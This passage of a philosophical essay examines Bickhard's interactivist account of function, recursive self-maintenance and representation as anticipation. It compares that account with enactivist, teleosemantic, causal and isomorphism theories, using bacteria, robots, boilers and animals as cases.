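
*Rethinking Biological Functions* defends the theory that functions are contributions to an organism's goals that a trait makes regularly and reliably, at appropriate rates and in appropriate conditions. This excludes the headache. But a defender of the theory has to specify the appropriate rates and conditions without defining them as "those in which the trait works as it should", since that would put the norm back into the definition. Mossio and colleagues cannot exclude the headache for being rare, because they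 hold that frequency is irrelevant to whether a contribution is functional.

Bickhard distinguishes serving a function from having one. A headache may once have served the function of saving a life, but headaches do not have that function, because nothing else in the body requires them in order to work. This agrees with ordinary usage about what headaches are for. But if a lucky headache can serve a function, success at this level means only that something helped a system to last. The case is therefore easier to accept on the modest reading of Bickhard's norms than on the reading that gives a system a stake in its existence.

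### Establishing a norm and following one

*The Challenge of Normativity* (*Adaptive Behavior*, 2025) sets a stricter test, under which behaviour is normatively guided only if the system can currently tell better conditions from worse ones and uses this ability to guide what it does. Lucky behaviour fails the test, and so does behaviour that is beneficial only because of past selection. The article also distinguishes establishing a norm from following one. High radiation is bad for people because of how their bodies work, and in that sense their bodies establish a norm. But people cannot sense radiation, so they cannot follow the norm unaided.

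The article then compares three minimal models to see whether any joins the two. Xavier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert, who work in the enactive tradition, modelled a network of chemical reactions that must maintain certain concentrations to survive. For each state outside the safe region, they calculated the smallest increase in food that would bring the network back. They call the resulting map of better and worse states a normative field. The modelled system does well by increasing its food whenever it can. However, the modellers added that tendency, and it does not arise from the reactions that make the food necessary.

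The thermodynamic model is a physical experiment in which researchers apply a high voltage to metal beads in a thin layer of oil, and the beads assemble into a tree-like structure that carries the current. The structure repairs itself after damage, changes shape to get round obstacles and moves towards sources of energy. It may only be drifting towards states that dissipate energy faster, even though it looks as if it is trying to survive. If so, those states happen to preserve the tree under the conditions the experimenters set up, and its persistence is due largely to the apparatus.

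Terrence Deacon's autogen is a theoretical molecular system that couples two processes. In the first, molecules speed up one another's production and yield a by-product. In the second, the by-product assembles into a shell that keeps those molecules from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the reactions can rebuild it. The organisation that has to persist also produces the behaviour that preserves it, which neither of the other models clearly achieves. But the autogen can only put itself back together, and cannot move towards better conditions while it is still intact.

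*The Challenge of Normativity* proposes that a system can follow a norm by means of a proxy, without detecting everything that affects its survival. The proxy is a gradient, a steady change in one condition such as the food supply, that roughly tracks how well the system is placed. The system's own self-maintaining organisation must also direct it along the gradient. A candle flame fails this test because it cannot detect that its wax is running low.

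## Recursive self-maintenance and the switching bacterium

A bacterium, unlike a candle flame, changes what it does when its food supply starts to fall. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, but if the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Bickhard takes this example from a 1974 essay by the psychologist Donald Campbell on how knowledge evolves. It illustrates the third claim in Bickhard's chain, which concerns systems that switch activities in this way. He calls them recursively self-maintenant.

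### What the definition requires

Bickhard gives the definition in a few sentences, which contain four requirements:

- The system can do at least two things.
- It differentiates conditions, which means that it ends up in one internal state or another depending on its surroundings.
- Its internal state determines which activity it performs. Bickhard calls this selection, but it need not involve any deliberation.
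- Selecting in this way tends to keep the system self-maintenant.

The bacterium can swim or tumble, and its internal state depends on whether the sugar around it is increasing. Swimming helps it when it is heading up the sugar gradient and harms it when it is heading down, so neither swimming nor tumbling alone would be enough to maintain it. Whether the bacterium also represents anything is a separate question.

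Bickhard uses "recursive" to mean that a system "self-maintains its property of being self-maintenant". When swimming stops helping a bacterium, the bacterium changes what it does until swimming helps again. A flame cannot adjust its burning in this way. The word may mislead readers who know it from programming, where a recursive function calls itself, whether or not this helps anything to persist. A cell can be recursive in Bickhard's sense without any part of it calling or describing itself.

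The philosopher Richard Campbell (2008), in *A process-based model for an interactive ontology*, describes how the switch works in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A network of proteins responds to changes in the concentration of an attractive chemical over time and adjusts how often the cell tumbles. When the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it travels further toward the chemical than away from it. The switch changes only the probability of tumbling, so a cell heading the right way still tumbles now and then.

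### Five units of energy

An invented example shows why the definition needs all four requirements. Suppose a cell holds 5 units of energy, uses 1 unit on every step and dies when it has none left. A step up the sugar gradient brings in 2 units, for a net gain of 1. A step down or a tumble brings in nothing, but a tumble gives the cell an even chance of heading up afterwards.

A cell that is heading down and can only swim will die in five steps. A cell that tumbles until it is heading up dies only if its first four tumbles all fail, because a fifth would use up its last unit of energy. The chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. If any of the four succeeds, the cell gains energy for as long as the gradient lasts.

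Having two activities is not enough to produce this result. A cell that swims or tumbles at random, whichever way it is heading, will eventually starve. It tumbles on half its steps, losing 1 unit of energy each time. On the other half it swims up about as often as down, so those gains and losses cancel out, and it loses half a unit per step on average. A cell with its switch reversed, which tumbles when heading up and swims when heading down, differentiates the two conditions perfectly and acts on the difference, but it always dies in five steps because none of them brings in energy.

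A tumble uses as much energy as a step down the gradient and gains the cell just as little. It is useful only because it may put the cell where swimming will feed it. Recursive self-maintenance adds this way of using energy now to restore the cell's ability to gain energy.

Selection only has to *tend* to keep the system going. A cell that starts to tumble with 2 units left has an even chance of dying, and tumbling cannot save a cell with 1 unit left. Success also depends on the surroundings. Richard Campbell points out that bacteria will swim up a gradient of saccharin, which does not feed them. In the example, a cell climbing such a gradient would starve in five steps even with a working switch. Bickhard accepts that autonomy always holds within some range of environments, so a cell can be recursively self-maintenant in a pond but not in a dish of saccharin.

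### Thermostats and robots

A thermostat turns a heater on and off according to the temperature, so it has two activities and selects between them by differentiating conditions. But it maintains the room's temperature, not itself, and would last just as well in a cold room or unused in a drawer. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, point out that a thermostat's target temperature is independent of the mechanism that reaches it, since someone else chooses the target. A living thing's regulation keeps it within the limits it must stay within to exist.

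A boiler with frost protection is a closer case. It fires when the water in its pipes is about to freeze, which protects the boiler itself by keeping the pipes from bursting. But a drained boiler can stand in a shed for years because, like a rock, it needs no continual supply of anything to persist. Frost protection only guards it against one kind of damage. The boiler is therefore not self-maintenant, so it cannot be recursively self-maintenant.

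A robot vacuum cleaner looks more like a bacterium because it cleans while it has enough charge and returns to its charger when its battery runs low, which gives it the energy to keep doing both. But in the Singularity Weblog interview *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, Bickhard says that robots as we currently conceive them are not far-from-equilibrium systems. A robot with a flat battery stays intact and will work again once somebody charges it, whereas a starved bacterium decays.

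This answer is right about the machine, but it does not settle the question for the machine's operation. Bickhard counts a candle's flame as self-maintenant, though not the candle itself, and the robot's running could be compared to the flame. The running needs electricity and helps to secure it by bringing the robot to the charger. It also includes switching between two activities depending on the battery. Bickhard cannot exclude the running on the grounds that people supply the charger, since people supply candles too. He could object that the running does not rebuild any of the robot's parts, but a flame does not rebuild its wick either. The running therefore seems to meet the definition of recursive self-maintenance, though it is a much simpler case than a bacterium. The same reasoning will matter for software that keeps itself running.

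Robots that eat are not very different. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* describes EcoBot-III, a robot from the Bristol Robotics Lab that feeds on houseflies and partly treated sewage. Its metal and plastic would last without food, although the microbes in its fuel cells would not. An earlier prototype from the same laboratory could find and catch slugs, but it could never have got enough energy from them to work by itself, even if it had switched perfectly between hunting and digesting.

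### A lucky draught and a dormant spore

Suppose a candle flame is burning low in stale air when someone opens a door, and the draught strengthens it. Unlike the thermostat's switching, this change helps the flame itself persist. But the flame has not selected anything. The draught came by chance, and a stronger one would have blown the flame out.

A critic could say that high burning and low burning are two activities, and that the flame selects between them according to how much oxygen it gets. Low burning even uses less oxygen, which suits a flame in stale air. To resist this objection, Bickhard has to say more about what counts as differentiating and selecting. Richard Campbell requires the system to contain some infrastructure that makes the shift. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly require the part that regulates to be partly independent of what it regulates. They say that candles and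 hurricanes can absorb some disturbance but cannot do anything to compensate for it.

A practical test is whether the response can be disabled without stopping the process that maintains the system. A mutation can disable the proteins that steer *E. coli* and leave the cell able to swim and digest sugar. Nobody could disable a flame's response to oxygen and leave it burning, because the response is just burning with more or less oxygen. The test also covers switches that involve no movement. When glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful, *E. coli* activates dormant genes that enable it to digest lactose, which also counts as recursive self-maintenance.

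Spores raise a different problem. Some bacteria respond to starvation by turning into a spore, a dried-out cell with a tough coat and almost no chemical activity. A spore can survive for years sealed in a tube, so by the test of isolation it is more like a rock than a flame. It is hard to call a dormant spore recursively self-maintenant, because it does little or nothing to maintain itself. Yet a bacterium that forms a spore is clearly switching activities in order to survive, even though the switch suspends its self-maintenance for a while.

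The simplest solution is to apply the definition to the whole cycle of growing, forming a spore and germinating when food returns. A system can then be recursively self-maintenant over a year even if it isn't self-maintenant every day. Bickhard leaves some room for this by writing that autonomous systems "cannot be isolated for long", and spores do slowly deteriorate. But he also holds that all living systems are autonomous, so he must either deny that a dormant spore is alive or accept that a living thing's autonomy can lapse and return.

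### Richard Campbell's ladder

Richard Campbell places the bacterium in an ontology, a general account of what kinds of things exist. He builds this ontology from a series of either-or divisions, each of which applies only to what passed the one before. The table shows the divisions up to human beings, with an example on each side.

| Division | Passes | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts through changes in its surroundings | a rock | a falling apple |
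| Holds together as a unit | a rock | a quantity of gas |
| Is far from equilibrium | a pumped chemical bath | an atom |
| Contributes to the conditions it depends on | a candle flame | a pumped chemical bath |
| Switches activities to stay self-maintenant | a bacterium | a candle flame |
| Can detect its own errors | a frog | a bacterium |
| Learns flexibly from the results of its actions | a rat | a frog |
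| Reflects on its own experience | a human being | a rat |

If someone throws a pebble over a frog's head, the frog may flick out its tongue and catch the pebble, but it then fails to eat it. On Campbell's account, the frog discovers that the situation offered nothing good to eat, though it learns nothing about pebbles as such. A rat can do more, since it can learn that pressing a blue bar brings food and pressing a red one does not. A hunting cheetah must account for its own limited energy, the risk of injury and the different ways prey escape or fight back. Human beings can also be aware of their own awareness.

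Campbell puts social institutions above persons because they have powers no individual has. For example, a university can award a degree, and the official who signs the certificate does so only in a role the university provides. But he admits that the either-or pattern fails here. Institutions consist of people, and children become reflective persons by growing up among institutions, so neither could have come first.

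The lower levels also fit the pattern less neatly. Campbell calls his divisions exclusive and exhaustive, yet he describes energy wells and far-from-equilibrium systems as the two ends of a range. A dormant spore seems to belong between them. The frog may also be at the wrong level, since toads that have been stung soon learn to leave bees alone. But a mistake about amphibians would not affect the distinction between detecting an error and learning from it.

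Bickhard's hierarchy of autonomy is only partially ordered, which means that one system can surpass another in some respects and fall short in others. A plant that secretes chemicals against a fungus and a bacterium that swims towards food are both regulating themselves, but there may be no answer to which is more autonomous, so a single ladder cannot represent the hierarchy. Bickhard also names different stages from Campbell's. For the later course of evolution, Bickhard's *Function, Anticipation, Representation* lists learning, emotions and reflexive consciousness. Bickhard and Campbell also disagree about the candle flame. Bickhard counts it as autonomous to the lowest degree, while Campbell does not count it as autonomous because the candle and the air provide most of what it needs. This difference is mostly about the word "autonomous", since they agree about what a flame can do.

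Campbell goes further and claims that action begins at the bacterium's rung. In his minimal sense, behaviour is an action if it is directed at a goal, can go wrong, and belongs to the organism as a whole. Swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It can go wrong, as the saccharin shows, and the whole bacterium swims, not one of its proteins. A thermostat also adjusts a heater to reach a target and can miss it, but Campbell excludes it by requiring that the error count against the actor's own self-maintenance. Whether a bacterium acts therefore depends on whether its persistence is a norm, which is the disputed step in Bickhard's theory of function.

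### Autopoiesis

The closest rival to Bickhard's notion is autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed. An autopoietic system continually produces its own components. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. A candle flame is not autopoietic, since it makes neither its wick nor its wax. Enactivism grew out of this idea at about the time Bickhard was starting work on his own theory.

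Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, suggest that self-maintenance and recursive self-maintenance arguably generalise Maturana and Varela's ideas. This is plausible for self-maintenance, because a cell helps itself persist by making its own parts, while a flame helps itself persist without making parts.

Recursive self-maintenance is not a generalisation in the same way, because a system can produce itself while hardly switching. Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside certain insects. Its surroundings barely change, and it has lost most of its means of responding to change. They consider it alive but not adaptive. If they are right, Richard Campbell is wrong to say that every organism contains the machinery for adjusting to its environment. Bickhard more carefully says that living systems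 are "generally" recursively self-maintaining.

Bickhard objects that autopoiesis describes how a system's components produce one another but leaves out the system's relation to its surroundings. A cell needs a flow of energy and matter to produce anything, but the definition does not mention one. In his view, a living thing consists of the interactions that maintain this flow, and is not a closed network that merely needs supplies. He also objects that autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a system either produces itself or does not. This leaves no way to describe a system that changes what it does, so autopoiesis cannot explain learning.

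Enactivists have changed their definitions partly to deal with such problems. In a definition that Bickhard discusses, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo describe an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another and are precarious, meaning that each would tend to run down without the network. Di Paolo also introduced adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and turn back. Bickhard thinks that adaptivity is an ad hoc addition that conflicts with the all-or-nothing idea beneath it, and that "precarious" is a normative word that enactivists never explain.

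Enactivists answer that Bickhard is largely attacking a position they have left. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn that the label "autopoietic enactivism" can mislead, because the main developments extend the original framework and perhaps depart from it. Barandiaran and Moreno had already made interaction with the environment part of what an autonomous system is, arguing that such a system achieves its unity only through a flow of matter and energy. Bickhard was still asking for something very close to this in 2016.

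His complaint about precariousness is weak for another reason. A process would run down without its neighbours, just as a flame goes out without oxygen, and both are physical facts. Bickhard bases his own norms on facts of that kind, so if they cannot support a norm for enactivists, they cannot support one for him. Nor is adaptivity clearly more ad hoc than his own second step. The flame shows that self-maintenance does not guarantee switching, so he also has to add switching as a further requirement. It is also consistent to say that an organism is either alive or dead and that living organisms regulate themselves more or less well. *Buchnera* is a good reason to keep the two ideas separate.

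Bickhard has a better case against the enactivist requirement that a system create its own unity or identity. Crabgrass spreads by runners, some living, some decaying and some dead, and there may be no fact about how many organisms a patch contains. But he cannot avoid questions of identity altogether. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that one must say what a system is before asking whether it has adjusted to its environment. The robot vacuum cleaner example supports their point, since the verdict depended on whether the system was the machine or its running. Either way, the system is clearly not autopoietic, because neither the machine nor its running makes the robot's parts.

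Bickhard also accuses enactivists of relying on an observer. Maturana and Varela taught that an observer makes all distinctions, and Bickhard finds the same reliance in later work that calls an encounter significant for an organism without explaining how it becomes significant. But Richard Campbell, who sides with Bickhard, also says that describing a bacterium as goal-directed requires an observer. He presumably means only that every description needs someone to give it, and enactivists can say the same about many of their own terms.

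The two approaches may be less opposed than Bickhard suggests. Vernon and colleagues distinguish the processes by which a system builds and repairs itself from those by which it gets what it needs from outside, and treat both as aspects of recursive self-maintenance. A bacterium needs both, since it must repair itself to keep swimming and find food to keep repairing itself. Bickhard's theory of representation, though, needs the switching more than the self-production, because a system that can do only one thing has no use for any indication of what to do next.

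## The case against representation as encoding

The switching bacterium's internal state varies with the sugar around it, but Bickhard holds that such a correspondence can never be enough to make the state represent the sugar. He calls the assumption that all representation is encoding "encodingism". In 1993 he argued that then-current approaches to content all made this mistake, more often through unexamined assumptions than openly.

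### Morse code and neutrinos

An encoding stands in for something by corresponding to it. In Morse code, three dots stand in for the letter "s", which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. The code works only for people who already know the dots, the letters and how they correspond. Morse code changes a message's form, but the content still comes from the letters.

Morse code depends on people who know it, and Bickhard adds an example from nature to show that this dependence is not limited to human conventions. Nuclear fusion in the sun releases particles called neutrinos. Detectors in a mine count them, and the count varies with the fusion by physical law. But physicists can learn about the sun from the count only because they already know about neutrino counts, fusion and the link between the two. Similarly, activity in the optic nerve varies with the light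 entering the eye, but nothing in that activity indicates what it corresponds to, or that it corresponds to anything at all.

Bickhard accepts that encodings exist and that people cannot do without them for some purposes. But he concludes that every encoding gets its content from some other representation, so not all representation can be encoding, and the earliest representations cannot have been encodings.

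If an encoding by definition borrows its content from another representation, it is hard to dispute that not all representations can be encodings, because the borrowing has to end somewhere. The disagreement is about theories that explain content by causes, structure or history. Their defenders think that a correspondence in the right setting can create content without anyone having to know about the correspondence. Bickhard counts these theories as encodingist too, but he needs further arguments to show that they fail.

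### Why a correspondence might not be enough

When someone looks at a wooden table, the resulting brain activity corresponds causally to the table. It also corresponds to events in the retina, the light in front of the eyes, the table as it was yesterday, the sunlight that fed the tree, and so on back to the Big Bang. Bickhard asks which of these relations makes the activity a representation of the table, since all of them are causal. He thinks that attempts to pick one out rely on an observer who can see both the person and the table. The example refutes the view that causal correspondence is sufficient for representation, but not theories that add a further requirement, as the main rivals to interactivism do.

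Piaget's copy argument holds that if our representations were copies of the world, we would have to know the world already in order to make them, as a portrait painter has to see the sitter. A critic can answer that copies often form without anyone knowing the original, as when light leaves an image on film. But such an image is not true or false in itself, so a copy needs something more to be a representation.

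Using an interpreter to explain what an encoding represents leads to a regress if the interpreter also relies on encodings. Suppose some part of the brain reads the activity of the optic nerve the way a telegraph operator turns dots into letters. That part would need representations of its own to connect the activity with things in the world. If those were encodings too, they would need another interpreter, and so on without end. Philosophers call such an inner reader a homunculus, or little man, because it already has the ability that the theory was supposed to explain. The regress does not arise if nothing reads the internal state. A lock does not interpret its key, and the proteins that make a bacterium tumble do not interpret the sugar level. A theory without an interpreter must then explain the state's content in another way, for example by what the state does.

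Bickhard also argues that encodings cannot explain new content, since they only pass on content that already exists. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it. A child might work out that a zebra is a striped horse, but only if the child can already think of stripes and horses. On this view, new concepts are combinations of old ones, so Fodor concluded that the basic ones must be innate.

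Bickhard replies that this only moves the problem from childhood to evolution. Some process must have produced the first contents, and Fodor gives no reason to think that a brain cannot do the same. In remarks published in 1980, Fodor said that he was "inclined to think that the argument has to be wrong". Bickhard's reply is a convincing criticism of innate concepts, but it is less effective against a causal theorist, who can say that an animal gains new content whenever it develops a new detector, without needing earlier content to build on.

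### Five conditions

Animals correct their mistakes and people learn from theirs, yet an old sceptical argument implies that neither is possible. To find out whether a representation is true, a person would have to step outside their own mind and compare the representation with the world. Nobody can do that, so nobody can detect their own errors. Bickhard blames encodingism for this result. If correspondences were our only access to the world, any check on one of them would have to rely on another. He infers that a theory is false if it leaves a system no way to detect its own errors, because it would make learning impossible. This leads him to five conditions that a theory of representation must meet:

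1. Error must be system-detectable, which means that a system can sometimes register an error in its own representation without an outside observer.
2. The content must be accessible, so that it can affect what happens inside the system.
3. The system must also have access to whatever it compares the content with.
4. The content must be internally related to the representation.
5. Representation must be able to emerge from things that represent nothing.

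An internal relation is one that a thing must have in order to be what it is. "Internal" here does not refer to physical location. An arc of a circle is internally related to the circle's centre, because every point on the arc must be the same distance from it. If someone bent the arc so that these distances differed, it would no longer be an arc of that circle. A coin lying on the centre is only externally related to it, because the coin would still be the same coin if someone moved it away.

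In Morse code, three dots are externally related to the letter "s", because they could have stood for "t" instead. Something else has to give them their content. If all representations were like this, each interpreter would need another interpreter to give its own representations content, and so on without end. Bickhard concludes that some representations could not be what they are without the content they have. The process that creates such a representation also creates its content, so new content can emerge.

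A representation has to be internally related to its content, not to the thing in the world. Bertrand Russell objected to the British idealists' view that a representation is internally related to the thing it represents, because changing the representation would then change the thing. Bickhard avoids this consequence by treating content as distinct from both the representation and the thing.

The step from external relations to interpreters is open to question. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, whether or not anyone interprets her as one. Content could likewise be an external relation that needs no interpreter. Bickhard's best answer is that such a relation might make no difference inside the animal, and then the animal could not use it to detect an error. The fourth condition therefore depends heavily on the first two. Bickhard claims that none of the standard theories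 meets any of the five conditions, and that anticipation meets them all.

### Four rival theories

On Millikan's theory, a representation has its content because of what natural selection or learning designed the system to do with it. For example, a honeybee's dance directs other bees to nectar, and turning the dance through 20 degrees corresponds to shifting the direction of the nectar by 20 degrees relative to the sun (Millikan, 2021, *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*). A dance that sends bees the wrong way is false, because the system evolved to use dances that match the nectar's direction. Bickhard accepts that this explains how a representation can be false, but he objects that the content consists in a history that no bee can consult, so a bee could not compare that content with anything. He also thinks such content has no effects, for the reason he gave about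 functions in the case of the two lions.

Fred Dretske's theory relies on what an individual learns. Suppose a pigeon learns that pecking a key brings grain when a light is on. Dretske would say that an internal state comes to cause the pecking because it indicates that grain is available. Bickhard objects that this "because" cannot be causal, since the pigeon has no access to the correlation between its internal state and the grain. Only an observer could connect the two, and the theory would then have to explain the observer's representations. This objection is too quick, because the pigeon can be changed by the correlation without noticing it, as each rewarded peck strengthens the connection between the state and pecking. Dretske has more trouble explaining exactly what the state represents. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories that base content on an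 agent's past struggle to give a state definite content while still allowing it to be wrong. If light and grain always went together in training, the pigeon's history may not settle whether its state is about the light or the grain. When the light comes on without grain, the state is correct if it represents the light but mistaken if it represents the grain.

Fodor explains content by lawful connections between mental symbols and things in the world, which makes error hard to accommodate. If the connection holds, the representation exists and is correct, and if it does not hold, there is no representation. Yet someone may mistake a horse for a cow on a dark night. Fodor answers that the horse triggers the "cow" symbol only because cows do, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a drug molecule that fits a receptor because it resembles dopamine,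 a signalling chemical in the brain. The drug's fit depends on dopamine's and not the other way round, which is the structure Fodor describes. But Bickhard points out in *Interactive Knowing* that there is no representation here, and at most a failure of function. Fodor could restrict his theory to symbols that already take part in thought, but he would then have to explain what makes something such a symbol.

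Robert Cummins explains representation by isomorphism, a matching between the parts of two things that preserves the relations among those parts. One of his examples is a toy car steered by a slotted card. As the card moves into the car, a peg follows the slot and turns the front wheels. If the slot has the same pattern of turns as a maze, the car gets through. Cummins calls what a representation ought to match on a given occasion its target, and a mismatch is an error. Bickhard replies that the card has no single structure. If the car responded to magnetism along the slot instead of the slot's shape, a different pattern in the same card would steer it. The card also does not determine the target. If the aim were to hit a wall at a certain point, the card that gets the car through the maze would be the wrong one.

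### Isomorphism and use

Millikan agrees with Bickhard that structure alone does not determine content. There are indefinitely many ways to divide an object into parts and to choose which relations among them count. Under a suitable rule, a data structure in a chess program could stand for any position on the board. But Millikan thinks this shows only that Cummins left out the "consumer", the part of the system that uses the structure. The right rule is the one the consumer was designed by selection or learning to follow. In the toy car, the peg and wheels are the consumer. They respond to the groove's shape and not its magnetism, and they determine which bends turn the car left.

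This also answers the regress of interpreters. A consumer only has to respond to a structure in a way that usually works, so it does not need to know what the structure represents. Bees that follow a dance can fly in the right direction without representing the relation between dances and nectar.

Bickhard anticipates part of this reply. He allows that someone might defend isomorphism as having accessible and internally related content, but answers that no physical object has one definite structure for the system to access. He also says that the issue becomes more interesting if the card counts as part of the system that uses it. But his answer is then much weaker, because the steering mechanism determines which structure is relevant.

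The choice of target is harder to settle. The peg and wheels determine where the car will go, but not whether it ought to get through the maze or hit a wall. For an animal, Millikan would look to what selection or learning favoured, while Bickhard would look to what helps the animal persist. Their disagreement about representation is largely the same as their disagreement about function, so an etiologist who was not persuaded by the example of the two lions has little reason to be persuaded here.

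### Being wrong and finding out

A theory can specify what makes a state false without specifying how the creature in that state could find out. *More about Error*, a chapter of Cummins's 1996 book, calls an error "forced" if the means of representation make it unavoidable. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, cannot represent ratios of temperature, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. Whether an error is forced depends on the scale and on what someone tries to represent with it, not on whether anyone notices. A creature with only one way of representing temperature might be unable even to formulate its mistake.

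Bickhard considers the objection that system-detectable error is too much to ask of a basic theory of representation. He answers that learning and error-guided behaviour both require it, and that both plainly occur. This supports the claim that a theory must allow for systems that detect their own errors, but not the stronger claim that a system must be able to detect its errors to represent anything. Similarly, an account of writing must allow for proofreading because some people proofread their letters, but a letter that nobody could check would still be writing.

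Bickhard's wording mostly fits the modest demand. He asks for detection that may be fallible and occasional, and he lists having a truth value and having a detectable truth value as separate properties. His theory of function also gives him a reason not to ask for more. A stopped heart fails to serve its function even if nothing in the body detects the failure, so he needs a special reason to require that falsehood be detected.

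The stronger claim is motivated by the worry that if only an outsider could discover that a frog's state was false, the falsehood might belong to the outsider's description and not to the frog. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a creature must be able to recognise an error to have made one. But a frog that swallows a lead pellet instead of a fly gets no food from it. That failure does not depend on an outsider's description, even if more is needed to make it a failure of representation.

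*Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues against the stronger claim on the grounds that the condition is unmotivated and would exclude the representations that researchers use to explain visual illusions. A stick half under water, for example, looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. If the visual system represents the stick as bent, it continues to do so despite that knowledge. A defender can reply that the person can pull the stick out and discover the error, even if the visual system cannot. The case therefore depends on whether "the system" means the whole person or only the part that produces the illusion.

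Mental illness in animals is a problem even for those who accept the stronger claim. In *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, Bielecka and Marcinów (2017) discuss Gus, a polar bear in New York's Central Park Zoo who swam in figures of eight for 80 per cent of his waking hours. When his keepers gave him barrels to play with, this fell to 10 per cent. Bielecka and Marcinów suggest that some compulsive or delusional behaviour in animals involves false representations that the animals cannot detect. On the stronger claim, those animals would not be misrepresenting anything. To avoid this result, they add Millikan's history of selection to Bickhard's account of function. But the past then helps determine whether an animal is misrepresenting its present situation, which Bickhard denies is possible.

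### Comparing two gauges

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski defend the importance of error detection without adopting the rest of interactivism. They begin with ordinary mistakes, such as Alice waiting for her usual 9:05 bus, unaware that the service ended the day before. Her waiting would look irrational if we could not say that she falsely believes a bus is coming. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, they conclude that we need misrepresentation to explain why sensible agents sometimes fail. This explanation works even if Alice never learns about the cancellation, so it does not by itself support a detection requirement.

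When Bielecka and Miłkowski discuss learning, they quote Fodor's comparison of a frog with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there. Macbeth can find out that he was mistaken, whereas Fodor thought a frog could never tell a fly from a pellet. For Bielecka and Miłkowski, an ability to recover from mistakes is evidence that a state has content, and it helps to show what the content is. For example, if an animal corrects itself after snapping at a pellet, there is more reason to think its state was about food and not about any small dark object.

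Bielecka and Miłkowski also distinguish error detection from ordinary feedback. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by opening or closing a valve when the speed changes, but it cannot respond to errors in its own measurement of the speed. A more advanced controller might have two independent speed indicators and adjust itself when they disagree, which would make it sensitive, at least to some extent, to the accuracy of its own readings. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* calls this kind of detection coherence checking. It is purely computational, so the explanation does not presuppose representation. Bielecka and Miłkowski add that many trained neural networks do no such checking while in use.

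By this standard a bacterium resembles the governor. Bickhard's simple example of system-detectable error is a bacterium that detects it is swimming down a sugar gradient. Bielecka and Miłkowski think that following a glucose gradient is mere tracking and requires no representation. They seem right that a fall in sugar need not be an error in anything the bacterium represents, since it may only mean that the bacterium's situation has got worse. A bacterium swimming up a saccharin gradient gets no signal even of that. To count the fall in sugar as an error, Bickhard has to show that the bacterium had been ready for something else to happen.

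The two speed indicators also weaken Bickhard's argument from scepticism. The controller can detect an error without stepping outside itself, by comparing one reading with another. This method is fallible, because a disagreement does not show which indicator is faulty, and both might be wrong in the same way. But Bickhard asks only for fallible and occasional detection, and a failed anticipation does not show which of its presuppositions was false either. A system whose states get their content from evolution or learning could therefore detect errors by comparing several of those states, without knowing anything about their history. The comparison cannot explain why either reading is about speed. Millikan would explain that by the history of how the system came to use the readings, and Bickhard by what the system is ready for when it acts on them.

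## Representation as the anticipation of interaction outcomes

When someone lifts a kettle they take to be full, they tense their arm for the weight. If the kettle is empty, their arm jerks upwards. They were prepared for a different outcome, even if they never thought about the kettle's weight. Bickhard holds that this kind of readiness is the most basic form of representation and that even a swimming bacterium has it. He calls what the bacterium does minimal representing.

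### The argument from activity to truth value

Bickhard gives the reasoning most fully in *The Interactivist Model*. In numbered premises, it runs:

1. A recursively self-maintenant system's activities contribute to its persistence only in some environments.
2. Starting an activity presupposes that the present environment is one of them.
3. This presupposition can fail.
4. The system is prepared for the activity to take a certain range of courses, and it can register a departure from that range.
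5. The activity therefore carries content that can be false, and false for the system itself.

The first premise is easy to accept, since swimming feeds a bacterium only when it is heading up a sugar gradient. But burning likewise sustains a candle flame only where there is oxygen, and Bickhard's account gives a flame no representations. The bacterium differs because it could have tumbled instead of swimming. In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard locates truth value in the triggering or selecting of activities, and a flame does neither.

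The argument depends more on the second premise. If this premise means only that the activity needs certain conditions to serve its function, it is beyond dispute, but needing a condition does not amount to claiming that it holds. A car engine needs petrol, yet an engine with an empty tank is not mistaken about the tank. For Bickhard's argument to work, starting an activity must amount to an implicit predication, which attributes suitability to the present environment much as "the milk is sour" attributes sourness to the milk.

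One of Bickhard's supports for this step is weak. He borrows from Richard Campbell an older sense of "true", meaning faithful, and says that an activity is true to a system's nature when it helps to maintain the system. But a friend can be false in this sense without having said anything false, so being unfaithful to a nature is not the same as being wrong about an environment. The bacterium's behavior gives Bickhard better support. It swims instead of tumbling because it has detected a difference in its surroundings, whereas an ordinary engine has no other activity to switch to when its fuel is low. Whether swimming works then depends on those surroundings.

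Critics may also suspect that using the word "presupposes" assumes the norm that the argument is meant to explain. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard acknowledges that his account of truth and content depends on a normative notion of anticipation. He answers that the norm comes from function, because anticipations help an organism select activities and good selections help it persist. He therefore assumes the norm openly, but the argument can be no stronger than his theory of function. On the modest reading of that theory, persistence is only a standard that no observer had to choose, and an unmet presupposition is a failure by that standard. The bacterium can fail in this sense, but this does not yet show that it can be mistaken.

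The third premise is easy to defend because a system selects its activities by a few signs, but whether they succeed also depends on many other conditions, which may not hold when the signs are present. For example, a bacterium may swim towards saccharin as it would towards sugar, although saccharin doesn't feed it.

The first three premises do not guarantee the fourth. A seed that germinates during a warm spell in January has begun an activity that will succeed only if the weather stays mild. If a frost follows, that presupposition was false, but the seedling may die without registering an error. Conversely, a machine can satisfy the fourth premise without the first. Many gas boilers wait a few seconds after ignition for a sensor to detect a flame, and shut off the gas if none appears. The boiler is set up for one course of events and registers a departure from it. But it does not need to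 heat anything in order to exist, so on Bickhard's account the departure is an error for the people who use the boiler, not for the boiler itself.

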